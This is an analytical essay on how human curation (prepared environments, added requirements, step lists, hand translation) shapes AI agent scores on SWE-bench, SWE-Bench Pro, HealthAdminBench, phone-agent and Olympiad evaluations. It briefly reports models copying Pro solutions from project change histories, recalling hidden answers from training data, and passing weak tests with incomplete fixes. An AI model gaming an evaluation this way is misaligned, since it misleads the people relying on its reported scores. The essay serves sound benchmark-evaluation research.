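Coding benchmarks need a lot of preparation because their builders take the task, the correct answer and the grader from work that programmers did for other reasons. A typical item begins with an issue, a fault report or feature request posted on a project's public page. In one issue, a user asked for pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, to show the data types that programmers note beside their variables. A developer wrote the fix and added tests, which check whether the code behaves as intended. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contains 2,294 such issues from 12 Python projects.

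The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, a grading program then runs two sets of tests that the agent can't see. One set fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix, so it should show whether the agent solved the problem. The other passes before and after the fix, and shows whether the agent broke anything else.

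Besides describing the fault, an issue may suggest a fix or point to the code that causes it. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) tested the effect of removing one kind of sentence at a time from issues. Most removals mattered little, but agents did worse without a suggested fix, especially if they also lost clues about where the fault was. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) withholds the issue and gives agents a faulty web application and an open-ended prompt, so they have to find the fault themselves.

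According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), the builders also filter the issues, keeping only fixes that changed a test file and dropping any that cause installation or runtime errors. A programmer at work has to repair code even when it has no tests or is hard to install.

### Preparing the software environment

Old code often doesn't run on a new computer because it depends on particular versions of other software. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, call preparing a working environment the most labour-intensive step in building these benchmarks, and cite one collection that needed more than 200 hours of this work. For *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), software engineers packed each project and everything it depends on into a container, which runs the same way on any machine. The team then ran each task's correct solution several times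 and dropped tasks whose results varied.

An agent that starts in such a container doesn't have to install anything or find out why a package fails. Those tasks take skill, and Zhang and colleagues built an agent specifically to do them. It reads the project's installation notes, chooses a base system, installs packages, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Installers normally fetch the newest packages, which may not work with old code, so the researchers limited the agent to versions released before the date of the code.

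Nobody seems to have run the same coding agents on the same benchmark with and without a prepared container, so the curation gap from providing one is unknown. A prepared container is realistic for a company whose programmers already have a working copy of their software, but less so for someone who asks an agent to repair an unfamiliar project from the internet. Preparing the environment can also make the grading more reliable, since in the original SWE-bench a badly configured environment could make the tests fail regardless of what the agent had written.

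### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible. In one task, a user had reported that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored its "copy" setting. The report didn't mention a warning, but to pass, an agent had to make the function issue one in the exact words the developers had chosen during a discussion the agent couldn't see.

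OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 disqualified the task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% were removed in all. About 540 tasks remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

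With the best agent software available, GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original benchmark. It solved 33.2% of Verified. The two scores cover different tasks, so the 17-point difference isn't a true curation gap, but the scores allow a rough estimate of GPT-4o's performance on the rejected tasks. If it solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that passed the filter, it must have solved about 8% of the others to reach 16% overall (0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683 × 8 ≈ 16). GPT-4o could therefore pass some of the rejected tasks, which fits OpenAI's description of its filter as probably overzealous.

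The review also left an easier mix of tasks. Reviewers judged that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% in Verified. To check whether this explained the rise in scores, OpenAI averaged scores over several agent programs and compared them within each level of difficulty. Scores still rose, most clearly among the easier tasks, which suggests that the reviewers mostly removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

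This check works better for unfair tests than for vague issues. Reviewers estimated how long a task would take assuming nothing was wrong with it, so a vague request counted as easy if the programming was easy. Removing vague requests also removed the work of finding out what the user wanted. But the agent had nobody to ask in this test, and a human programmer in the same position would often have failed too.

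### SWE-bench-Live

Zhang and colleagues built SWE-bench-Live from 1,319 issues posted since January 2024 in 93 projects. Their best agent, OpenHands running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings. The researchers suspect that models and agents are fitted too closely to the older benchmark, which may also have been in the models' training data.

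The choice of projects explains little of the drop. On the 216 new issues from projects that also appear in SWE-bench, the agent solved 23%, still 20 points below its score on Verified. The size of the fix may matter more. The agent solved 48% of the new tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but under 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files. Deng and colleagues count 161 of Verified's 500 tasks that need only one or two changed lines.

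The lack of human review could also explain much of the difference. A program assembled SWE-bench-Live and checked that the developer's own fix passed consistently, but nobody checked whether other correct fixes would pass. On the original SWE-bench, GPT-4o's score had roughly doubled when reviewers removed tasks that could reject correct fixes, though the projects stayed the same. The fall from 43.2% to 19.25% is proportionally similar. If developers reviewed a sample of the new tasks in the same way, the agent's score on the tasks they kept would show how much of the fall remained.

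### Requirements and interface names in SWE-Bench Pro

For SWE-Bench Pro, people added missing details to the tasks instead of discarding every vague one. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, and the correct solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files. For each task, people rewrote the original issue and the developers' notes into a problem statement. A list of requirements adds details that the hidden tests check, and an interface section names any new functions or classes that the tests use.

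One task comes from Open Library, a project that aims to have a web page for every book. The problem statement is a request to use Google Books as a backup source when Amazon has no information about a book. The eight requirements add much more detail. One gives the name of the new function, "stage_from_google_books", which an agent would be unlikely to guess exactly. Another gives the file and the list where the new source must appear. A third specifies that new identifiers must be added to a book's record without replacing the old ones, which a careful engineer might have worked out from the code.

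Deng and colleagues write that the requirements state the expected behaviour without prescribing how to implement it. They also tested two models without the requirements and interface sections:

| Model | With the additions | Problem statement only | Curation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% | 17.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% | 14.5 points |

Both models lost about two thirds of their score. Each had at most 50 turns and $2 per task. GPT-5 reached 41.8% in the main results, apparently without the cost limit, so the drop may be different for an agent with looser limits.

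### Unfair tests or missing help

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the tests. Without the additions, agents write more varied solutions, and tests that expect one particular solution reject other valid ones. If so, the additions corrected for a flaw in the tests, and 8.4% understates what GPT-5 could do.

The additions may instead have covered part of the engineer's work, because they specified where to make changes and which unusual cases to handle, and in effect divided the job into smaller ones. If so, 25.9% overstates what GPT-5 could do from an ordinary request. The Open Library requirements include both kinds of help, so both explanations are probably partly right.

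Engineers could separate these two effects by grading the unaided solutions by hand. GPT-5 passed about 189 of the 731 public tasks with the additions and 61 without them, a net difference of 128. Suppose it passed those 128 tasks only with the additions. If engineers found that 100 of its unaided solutions to them did what the problem statement asked, unfair tests would explain most of the gap. If they accepted only 20, much of the gap would come from the additions helping GPT-5 solve the tasks.

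The engineers should judge solutions against the problem statement, without knowing which ones were written with help. They should also grade the aided solutions, because faulty ones may have passed weak tests. Project maintainers would be well suited to this, since they already decide which changes to accept. It would take less work to rewrite the tests to check only what the problem statement requires, then run both sets of solutions through them.

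### Experiments with hints and looser tests

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a study with IBM, varied the amount of help on 68 Pro tasks in which the fix and the hidden tests share new names. The study used its own imitations of Pro's additions, with descriptions written by a language model that had seen the correct solution:

| Model | No hints | Names only | Names, locations and how to call the functions | The same plus descriptions |
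|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 54.4% | 73.5% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3% | 22.1% | 29.4% | 27.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 14.7% | 23.5% |

The third column gives roughly the information in the first line of each new function, without explaining what the function should do. This information helped all three models, which supports the view that the tests require details an agent can't know. Only MiniMax also benefited from the descriptions, which it may have needed to do the work.

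The results are too unstable to determine how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Each model attempted each task only once. In another run, with the descriptions formatted differently, DeepSeek reached 72.1% with all the information, compared with 27.9% here. Luna's 55.9% without hints shows that missing names don't always make a task impossible. Luna may have followed the project's naming habits or remembered the published solution.

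*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified. The models read the issue and tests for each task and judged whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. On tasks already known to be sound or to have overly strict tests, the two models together flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of Verified. One of these tasks asks an agent to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters a huge year, but the test also requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0".

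A language model then loosened the flagged tests. The researchers reran 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 best entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard, and 61% passed. For comparison, they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed solutions passed. Many of those had missed a related case that the original test rightly covered, so the 61% probably includes some faulty solutions. If all of the 61% were valid, the 30 entries would each gain 7 to 12 points.

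The two judges also flagged 35% of the public Pro tasks, even though they had read the requirements and interface names that people had added. These additions therefore did not make all the tests fair. The researchers did not loosen and rerun the Pro tests, so the 35% figure has less support than the one for Verified.

### Requests as users write them

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on tasks in their original wording and in the style of ordinary requests. Of 718 requests that people had made to coding agents, 88% described little more than what was wrong or what feature the person wanted, compared with 7% of the tasks in Verified and Pro. The researchers rewrote 381 of the Verified and Pro tasks in the style of the real requests, keeping the code and the hidden tests the same. Seven models scored 4.0 to 8.0 points lower on the rewritten tasks, with an average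 drop of 6.4 points.

The loss is much smaller than in the Pro experiment, so ordinary wording does not necessarily cause a large drop in an agent's performance. For faults, stating the desired behaviour raised performance by about 8 points, while including steps to reproduce the fault made no measurable difference. The hidden tests stayed the same, so some of the loss could again come from tests that check details missing from the shorter request.

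In practice, an agent could ask about missing details. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tool-use tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had been able to solve and deleted two pieces of information from each. The model then solved 38.7% of them, or 80.6% when it could question a simulated user. These weren't programming tasks, but the results suggest that testing an agent with no one to ask can make missing information look more damaging than it would be at work.

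### OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had serious faults, even though they had passed human review in 2024. The rate for the other tasks could be much lower, since OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3.

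In the pyreverse task, one of the faulty ones, the tests require a function called "get_annotation". That name isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another task, the tests cover three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one.

Such faults can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the name from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

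OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the broken share as about 30%.

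The faults include tests that are too strict or too weak, missing requirements and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose description specified one space but whose hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

The best scores on Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this rise may come from more generous test conditions, because the starting figure matches a GPT-5 score that Deng and colleagues obtained under their $2 limit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed the hidden details, reproduced them from its training data, or submitted incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted. It may also have solved some of those tasks properly,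 since a faulty test can still accept a correct solution.

### Faults that raise scores

Weak tests raise scores by accepting incomplete solutions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a charting program that should handle missing values in either of two columns. The test covers only rows in which both values are missing, so an agent could pass without handling rows in which only one is missing. The paper estimates that weak tests overstate performance on SWE-bench Verified by 2.3%.

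The effect may be larger. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original Verified tests had accepted from the 30 best entries. For an agent with a score of 75%, losing a fifth of its solutions would lower the score by 15 points, more than any of those entries could have gained from looser tests. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 61.2% of 242 Pro tasks, but that a search for counterexamples confirmed only 17.4%. That search compared the code with a formal specification, which may require more than the user asked for.

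Some tests reject correct solutions and others accept wrong ones, so it can be unclear whether a given score is too high or too low. A fair regrading has to both loosen the overly strict tests and add stronger ones, since doing only the first would raise every score and doing only the second would lower every score.

### DeepSWE and short prompts

In June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reported that some models had copied Pro's solutions from the projects' change histories, which were evidently still readable in the prepared environment.

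DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that people wrote the tasks from scratch and never published the solutions in the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them. People also wrote a separate grading program for each task, which checks what the software does rather than requiring one particular solution. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the prompts are shorter than Pro's, although the solutions need about 5.5 times as much code.

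Agents can score well even when prompts are short. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding program Codex, scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. Its overall score rose from 65 to 76 when DeepSWE replaced Pro. The tasks changed along with the prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, but it suggests that a strong agent can manage without a long list of requirements when the grader accepts different solutions.

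DeepSWE's prompts still leave some details open. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classes 29 of the 113 prompts as underspecified because each omits at least one requirement that most successful models don't meet. These requirements come from tests the audit added, so an unclear prompt doesn't always affect the official score. In one task, the prompt doesn't specify what a status flag should show before any text appears on the screen, and the official tests accept either interpretation.

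## Dividing a long task into steps for the agent

The requirements that people added to SWE-Bench Pro tasks in effect broke each programming job into smaller ones. In tests of office work, people sometimes explicitly write out the steps for the agent.

One such job is getting an insurer's approval before a patient receives treatment. *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can’t Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes the steps. A clerk opens the patient's chart, notes the diagnosis and procedure codes, and downloads the clinical documents. The clerk then enters the details on the insurer's website, attaches the documents, submits the request, and returns to the chart to record the confirmation.

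This list gives the agent the order of the work, including that it must collect the documents before it leaves the chart. Each step is a small goal with a recognizable end, so the agent is less likely to stop early. If a person also checks each step and restarts the agent from a correct position after a mistake, the mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the job.

### Scoring steps and handing them over

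For *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) built 135 tasks of this kind after watching hospital staff for more than 100 hours. The agent works in simulated versions of a hospital record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. The researchers divided the tasks into 1,698 subtasks, such as finding a diagnosis code or attaching the right document. Subtask success is the share of subtasks the agent does correctly, and task success is the share of tasks in which it gets every subtask right.

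The researchers used the subtasks only for scoring. The agent did each task from beginning to end, and graders then checked which parts it had done correctly. Subtask success measured this way involves no more human help than task success, so the difference between the two is not a curation gap. Dividing a task helps the agent only when it receives the list of steps, or when somebody starts it partway through with the earlier steps already done.

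In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of tasks. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (Shi, Huai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference for robots doing household tasks that combined speech, web services, appliances and physical work. On the hardest tasks, its system completed about 80% of subtasks with either a robot arm or a wheeled robot, but only 50.0% of whole tasks with the arm and 54.2% with the wheeled robot.

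### How errors accumulate

If an agent does each step correctly with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ. The tasks have 1,698 / 135 ≈ 12.6 subtasks on average, so with independent errors, a success rate of 89.7% per subtask would give a task success rate of 0.897 to the power of 12.6, or about 25%. Claude completed about 52% of the tasks, roughly twice as many.

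The same is true of the two systems that worked from screenshots with their developers' own computer-use software:

| System | Subtask success | Task success if errors were independent | Actual task success | Steps missed in an average failed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, text version of the screen | 89.7% | 25% | 51.9% | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's software | 78.4% | 5% | 36.3% | about 34% |
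| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's software | 82.8% | 9% | 26.7% | about 23% |

The last column, the average share of steps missed in a failed task, explains most of the discrepancy. All the missed steps lie in failed tasks, so this average is the share of missed steps divided by the share of failed tasks. For the first row, it is 10.3 / 48.1 ≈ 21%, or between two and three steps. Errors cluster because one mistake often causes another, so an agent can miss several steps while failing only one task. For example, an agent that never downloads a document can't attach it, and one that never submits a request has no confirmation to record.

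Differences in task length also affect the overall success rate. If each step independently had an 89.7% chance of success, agents would complete about 35% of tasks if half had 5 steps and half had 20, compared with 26% if every task had 12.5 steps.

Clustering also explains how Claude could complete more tasks than GPT-5.4 while getting fewer steps right, since its errors were concentrated in fewer tasks. Someone choosing software to process insurance requests should prefer the agent that completes more tasks, because a single omission can invalidate a request. The better choice is less obvious if a clerk will check and finish the agent's work.

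The difference between subtask and task success is an unreliable measure of how badly errors cascade, though Shi and colleagues interpret it that way. If ten tasks of ten steps contain ten errors in total, subtask success is 90% however the errors are distributed. Task success is 0% if each task contains one error, but 90% if a single task contains all ten. A large difference can therefore come from small, isolated mistakes in many tasks rather than from cascading errors.

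### Written guidance and a text version of the screen

The 51.9% result already includes two kinds of human help. One is written guidance on using the websites. The other is a text version of the screen, in which every button and field has a stable name, so the agent doesn't have to locate it in a picture. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse without either of them:

| What Claude Opus 4.6 received | Task success |
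|---|---|
| Text version and written guidance | 51.9% |
| Screenshots and written guidance | 14.8% |
| Text version, no written guidance (35 tasks) | 25.7% |

The text version added 37 points when the agent also had guidance. Bedi and colleagues note that real insurers' websites rarely provide such clean labels, so 51.9% is an optimistic estimate for an agent that has to use those sites. The text version also let the agent download or upload a file with a single command, which may explain part of the gain.

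The effect of the guidance is less certain. The 25.7% figure comes from a run on 35 randomly chosen tasks, which Bedi and colleagues describe as unguided in one place and guided in another. It was probably unguided, because Claude completed nine of the tasks and should have completed about 18 with guidance. If so, guidance raised the completion rate by roughly 26 percentage points. The effects of guidance and the text version can't be added together, because the text version helped more when the agent also had guidance.

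The researchers call this guidance general, but it partly divides the work into steps. For an insurance request, it lists the pages of the record to visit, in order, and includes a step to download every document before opening the insurer's site. This step addresses a failure the researchers often saw, in which agents reached the insurer's form, discovered that they needed something from the record, and rarely went back for it.

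The guidance also identifies the pages that graders expect the agent to visit. A clerk who found the diagnosis code on another page would have done nothing wrong, so part of the gain from guidance may come from compensating for an overly strict test. The researchers could measure that part by giving agents the list of graded pages without the advice on how to do the job.

### Complete instructions for one task

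To check that the tasks were possible, Bedi and colleagues also wrote a complete set of steps for each one. They left results obtained with these steps out of their reported scores because nobody would have such instructions in practice. According to Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a page that tracks results on the benchmark, the instructions raised agents' scores above 90%. Steel.dev doesn't specify which agents, but if Claude Opus 4.6 with the text version was among them, its curation gap would be at least 38 points.

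The instructions divide the task into steps, but they also make decisions for the agent. In one task, the agent has to process an order for a patient's feeding pump. The insurer requires a recent examination, but the one on file is more than six months old, so the agent should stop and record the reason. Handler reports that many systems continue anyway, although they can read the date. The written steps tell the agent to open the examination and not to send the fax, because the examination has expired. An agent that follows them doesn't have to make the decision the task was designed to test.

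A fairer test of the effect of dividing the task into steps would be to tell the agent only to check the documents, decide whether the order can proceed, and act on that decision. Comparing its results with those under the complete instructions would separate the benefit of being given the steps from that of being given the answer.

### Lists of subgoals

Some benchmarks can be run with or without dividing the task into steps. Cybench, a 2024 collection of 40 computer-security exercises, was an early example. In its unguided mode the agent received only the final goal, and in its guided mode it worked through subtasks that people had written. With guidance, GPT-4o's score rose from 12.5% to 17.5% of the exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. GPT-4o therefore solved two more exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one fewer, differences too small to establish whether guidance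 helped.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger matched comparison. Agents attempted the same tasks, such as setting an alarm or adding a contact, in 52 Android apps. In one condition the agent received only the instruction, and in the other it also received a short list of subgoals. Five agents, all small or medium-sized models that the researchers ran themselves, attempted the tasks in both conditions, producing 5,165 pairs of runs.

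The subgoals made little difference overall, lowering success by about half a point across all the pairs. In five categories of app, including messages and maps, success rose from 37.8% to 40.9% (a reported gain of 3.2 points before rounding). In the other five, including notes and calendars, it fell from 18.3% to 14.8%. Individual agents varied more, with one gaining 9.6 points in the first group of categories and another losing 10.7 in the second.

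Tran and colleagues explain that a subgoal specifies what the agent should do but not where to find the control in an unfamiliar app. Finding the controls was evidently a large part of the difficulty. Across 11 agents working from instructions alone, success on the same tasks was 11.4 points lower in new apps than in the apps of an established benchmark.

The result may not hold for steps written by a person. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the lists from the instruction alone, without seeing the app, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that some may be incomplete or wrong. A person who knew the app could write a better list and would probably name the menus and buttons. The hospital instructions named them and also included rules that the agent might not have known. A bare list of subgoals seems to add little when the agent can already work out what the task requires, as it usually can for setting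 an alarm.

### Systems that divide tasks themselves

Developers can reply that it no longer matters much whether a human divides the task, because current systems can plan their own work. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent, Minitap, that assigns five roles to language models. A planner divides the user's goal into ordered subgoals, and a second model tracks which of them are complete. The other three record the state of the phone, decide what to do next, and turn the decision into taps and typing. If a subgoal fails, the planner makes a new plan.

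The researchers tested an early version on 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks, running each task twice:

| Version | Task success |
|---|---|
| All five roles | 79.4% |
| One agent in place of the five, with most of the other aids | 53.3% |
| One agent without the other aids | 41.7% |

Replacing the five roles with one agent lowered performance by 26.1 points, with a confidence interval from 16.7 to 35.6. Removing any one of the other aids made no significant difference.

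The 26 points can't all be credited to the list of subgoals, because the one-agent version also lost the separation between planning, observing and acting. Another experiment suggests that planning was the easy part. Success stayed at 79.4% when the researchers gave every role except the deciding one to a small model, but fell to 10.0% when they gave it the deciding role too. A weak planner was therefore good enough for these tasks, which fits the small effect of subgoals in Tran and colleagues' study.

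Favreau and colleagues attributed only 12 of the single agent's 105 failures to confusion over its progress or the current state of the phone, so losing track of the steps was not its main problem either. Fixing all 12 would have raised its score by about 7 points. The five roles may have helped in other ways, for example by letting the deciding model handle only one screen and one subgoal. The full system also took about twice as long per task as the simplest single agent, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

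Whatever the source of the gain, Minitap's division of the work counts as the system's own ability because no person has to plan each task. The same is true of the five-role diagnostic program of Nori and colleagues. Instructions that a person writes for one patient's feeding pump are of little use for the next patient, so a hospital relying on them would need an employee to work out every order first. A score obtained with such instructions reflects the combined ability of the employee and the agent.

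This reply is convincing for tests in which the system starts with only the goal. It doesn't justify a score from a test in which people wrote the steps, because only a run without those steps can show whether the system could have written them.

### When people build the software around one test

The distinction is less clear when people write software or instructions that serve many tasks but only in one setting. Favreau and colleagues studied the early version of Minitap and then improved it. They disclose that the wording of the user's goal triggers a few of the changes. Average success on the full set of 116 AndroidWorld tasks rose from 83.2% to 98.0%. The final test used new details, such as dates and names, but the same kinds of task that the developers had worked on.

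They also tested both versions on a benchmark they had never used during development, where the gain was 7.1 points, with an interval from slightly below zero to 14.7. The smaller gain may mean that some of the improvement was specific to AndroidWorld, although the two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. No person helps Minitap during a task, but part of its performance on AndroidWorld may depend on what its developers learned about those tasks beforehand.

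Even general-purpose software can change a model's score substantially. With the same screenshots and written guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of the hospital tasks when run in Bedi and colleagues' standard program and 36.3% when run in Anthropic's computer-use software. The difference was smaller for an older model on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Princeton HAL's *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* lists scores of 42.2% with a program called CORE-Agent and 33.3% with the site's generalist agent. A model's score in one program therefore may not hold in another.

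Instructions for a particular website are a borderline case. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic gave its agents a file of instructions for each of the simulated sites, and by June 2026 its best models had completed 51.9% of the hospital tasks. Anthropic does not consider these results directly comparable with those of Bedi and colleagues. A hospital that sends thousands of requests to the same insurers could reasonably prepare such files once, much as it trains a new clerk, so for that hospital they are part of the system. But if the claim is that the agent can handle any insurer's website, the files count as human help, because somebody would have to provide new instructions for each new site.

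People can also help an agent through training. Bedi and colleagues used their complete instructions to produce worked examples of 100 tasks, then trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 on them. Its success rate on the 35 remaining tasks rose from 17.1% to 40.0%. The trained model no longer needed instructions for each task, so the improvement counts as its own ability. But all the tasks used the same simulated sites, so the result doesn't show whether the training would help with another insurer's site.

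### Hints and fresh starts during a run

People can also help after the agent has started, by pointing out a mistake or letting it try a step again. This can greatly increase the completion rate on a long task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of doing each of ten steps correctly. Without help, it completes 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of tasks. If a person notices every failed step and allows one more attempt with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time. The agent then completes about 90% of tasks, even though its chance of success on any single attempt at a step is still 90%.

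Much of this help consists of noticing the mistake. If the agent can detect half of its own failures and retry those steps once, it completes about 57% of tasks without help. Shi and colleagues built such a check into their robots. A model regularly examines camera images while the robot moves. If it detects that the robot has dropped an object, for instance, it stops the movement and the planner makes a new plan. Their system completed 50.0% of the hardest robot-arm tasks, and the best rival system completed 43.8%. The advantage is uncertain because there were only eight such tasks, each tried three times. If a person had put a dropped bottle back in the robot's hand, the result would also have measured that person's attention.

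Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee that the agent will fix it. Minitap reads typed text back from the phone to check whether it arrived correctly. In 387 checks, it found 14 mismatches, but only two led to a corrected entry. The calculation above assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This will often be too optimistic, because the agent may repeat whatever caused the failure.

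Telling an agent that it has made a mistake gives it another chance to find the cause, but telling it that the examination has expired gives it the answer. If evaluators allow hints, they could record the exact wording and score the run as unaided up to the first hint. One test would then give both aided and unaided results, although the unaided result would miss any later recovery the agent might have made on its own.

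Restarting a whole task is also a form of help when somebody else has to recognise the successful attempt. The 100% in the title of Favreau and colleagues' paper is the share of tasks that Minitap solved in at least one of three runs. It solved 94.0% of tasks in all three. The higher figure is relevant to a user who can see at a glance whether an alarm is set and try again if it isn't. It is less relevant to sending messages or filing insurance requests, because a failed attempt may already have sent something wrong.

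Most tests also reset the agent between cases, so nothing carries over from earlier work. WBOC's *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*, a company announcement about the CHI-Bench benchmark, reports that the best agent passed 28% of cases in the ordinary test. When agents had to handle 25 cases in one session, the best system completed under 4%. If both figures are shares of individual cases, working without a reset lowered the best score by at least 24 percentage points. A program can easily open a new session for each case, so resets don't have to depend on a person. They would be harder to arrange in work where the agent has to remember earlier cases.

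## Choosing and formalising problems in mathematics and science

Researchers have to find a problem worth solving, whereas an insurance clerk receives each request ready-made. People who use AI for research can pick a problem that the system seems likely to solve, state it in a form the system can use, and choose which of the system's outputs to pursue. The first two steps are human curation because they happen before the model starts. Choosing among outputs happens afterwards, but it determines which results the public hears about. A selected output also becomes curated input if people give it back to the model for another attempt.

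### Translating problems for the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The problems must also be stated in formal language for AlphaProof, so people translated them by hand, as Google DeepMind (2024) disclosed when it announced the results.

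Some problems need little translation, such as one that asked for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n* for every positive whole number *n*, where the brackets mean rounding down. A problem about a snail crossing a board with hidden monsters needs more, because the translator has to decide how to represent the board, what the snail learns from each attempt, and what counts as a strategy. AlphaProof solved the first problem but not the second, so translation didn't make every problem easy.

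With this help, the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest, according to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. The systems took minutes to solve one problem but up to three days for others, whereas students have two sessions of 4.5 hours.

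AlphaProof had already trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, but in a contest it leads to a proof of the wrong statement. This is probably why Google DeepMind relied on people to translate the contest problems.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that, a year later, a version of its Gemini model worked directly from the official problem text, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. It scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, announced a gold-level result on the same problems with an experimental language model.

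The results from the two years aren't directly comparable, because the problems, the model and the computing time all changed. AlphaProof could not have started without a hand translation of the problems. But Gemini solved one more problem without a translation, and in less time, which shows that the need for hand translation was a limitation of one kind of system, not of AI in general.

Gemini still had other help in 2025. Google DeepMind gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some general tips for the Olympiad. The contest's organisers had also chosen problems that have known solutions and that a very good student can solve in about an hour and a half, so there is good reason to try again when a system fails at first. There is no such assurance for an open research problem, which may be false as stated or may need methods that don't exist yet.

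### The human share in recent discoveries

In research, a model now often finds a proof in ordinary mathematical language first, and then people or models translate it into Lean so that a computer can check it. A bad translation no longer stops the model from solving the problem, but it could lead the computer to confirm a slightly different statement from the one intended. Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

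In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT with "no human input", using 14 million output tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that involve up to three variables each. The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with *n*. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) disproved this with an algorithm whose running time is 2 to the power of a number that grows more slowly than *n*. After the model found the core of the algorithm, Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

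The phrase "no human input" fits the search for the algorithm but leaves out who set the problem and how. The wording of the task could matter a great deal because many researchers had built on the hypothesis. An instruction to look for a faster algorithm would already have pointed the model in the less popular direction, while an instruction to settle the question either way would have left that choice to the model.

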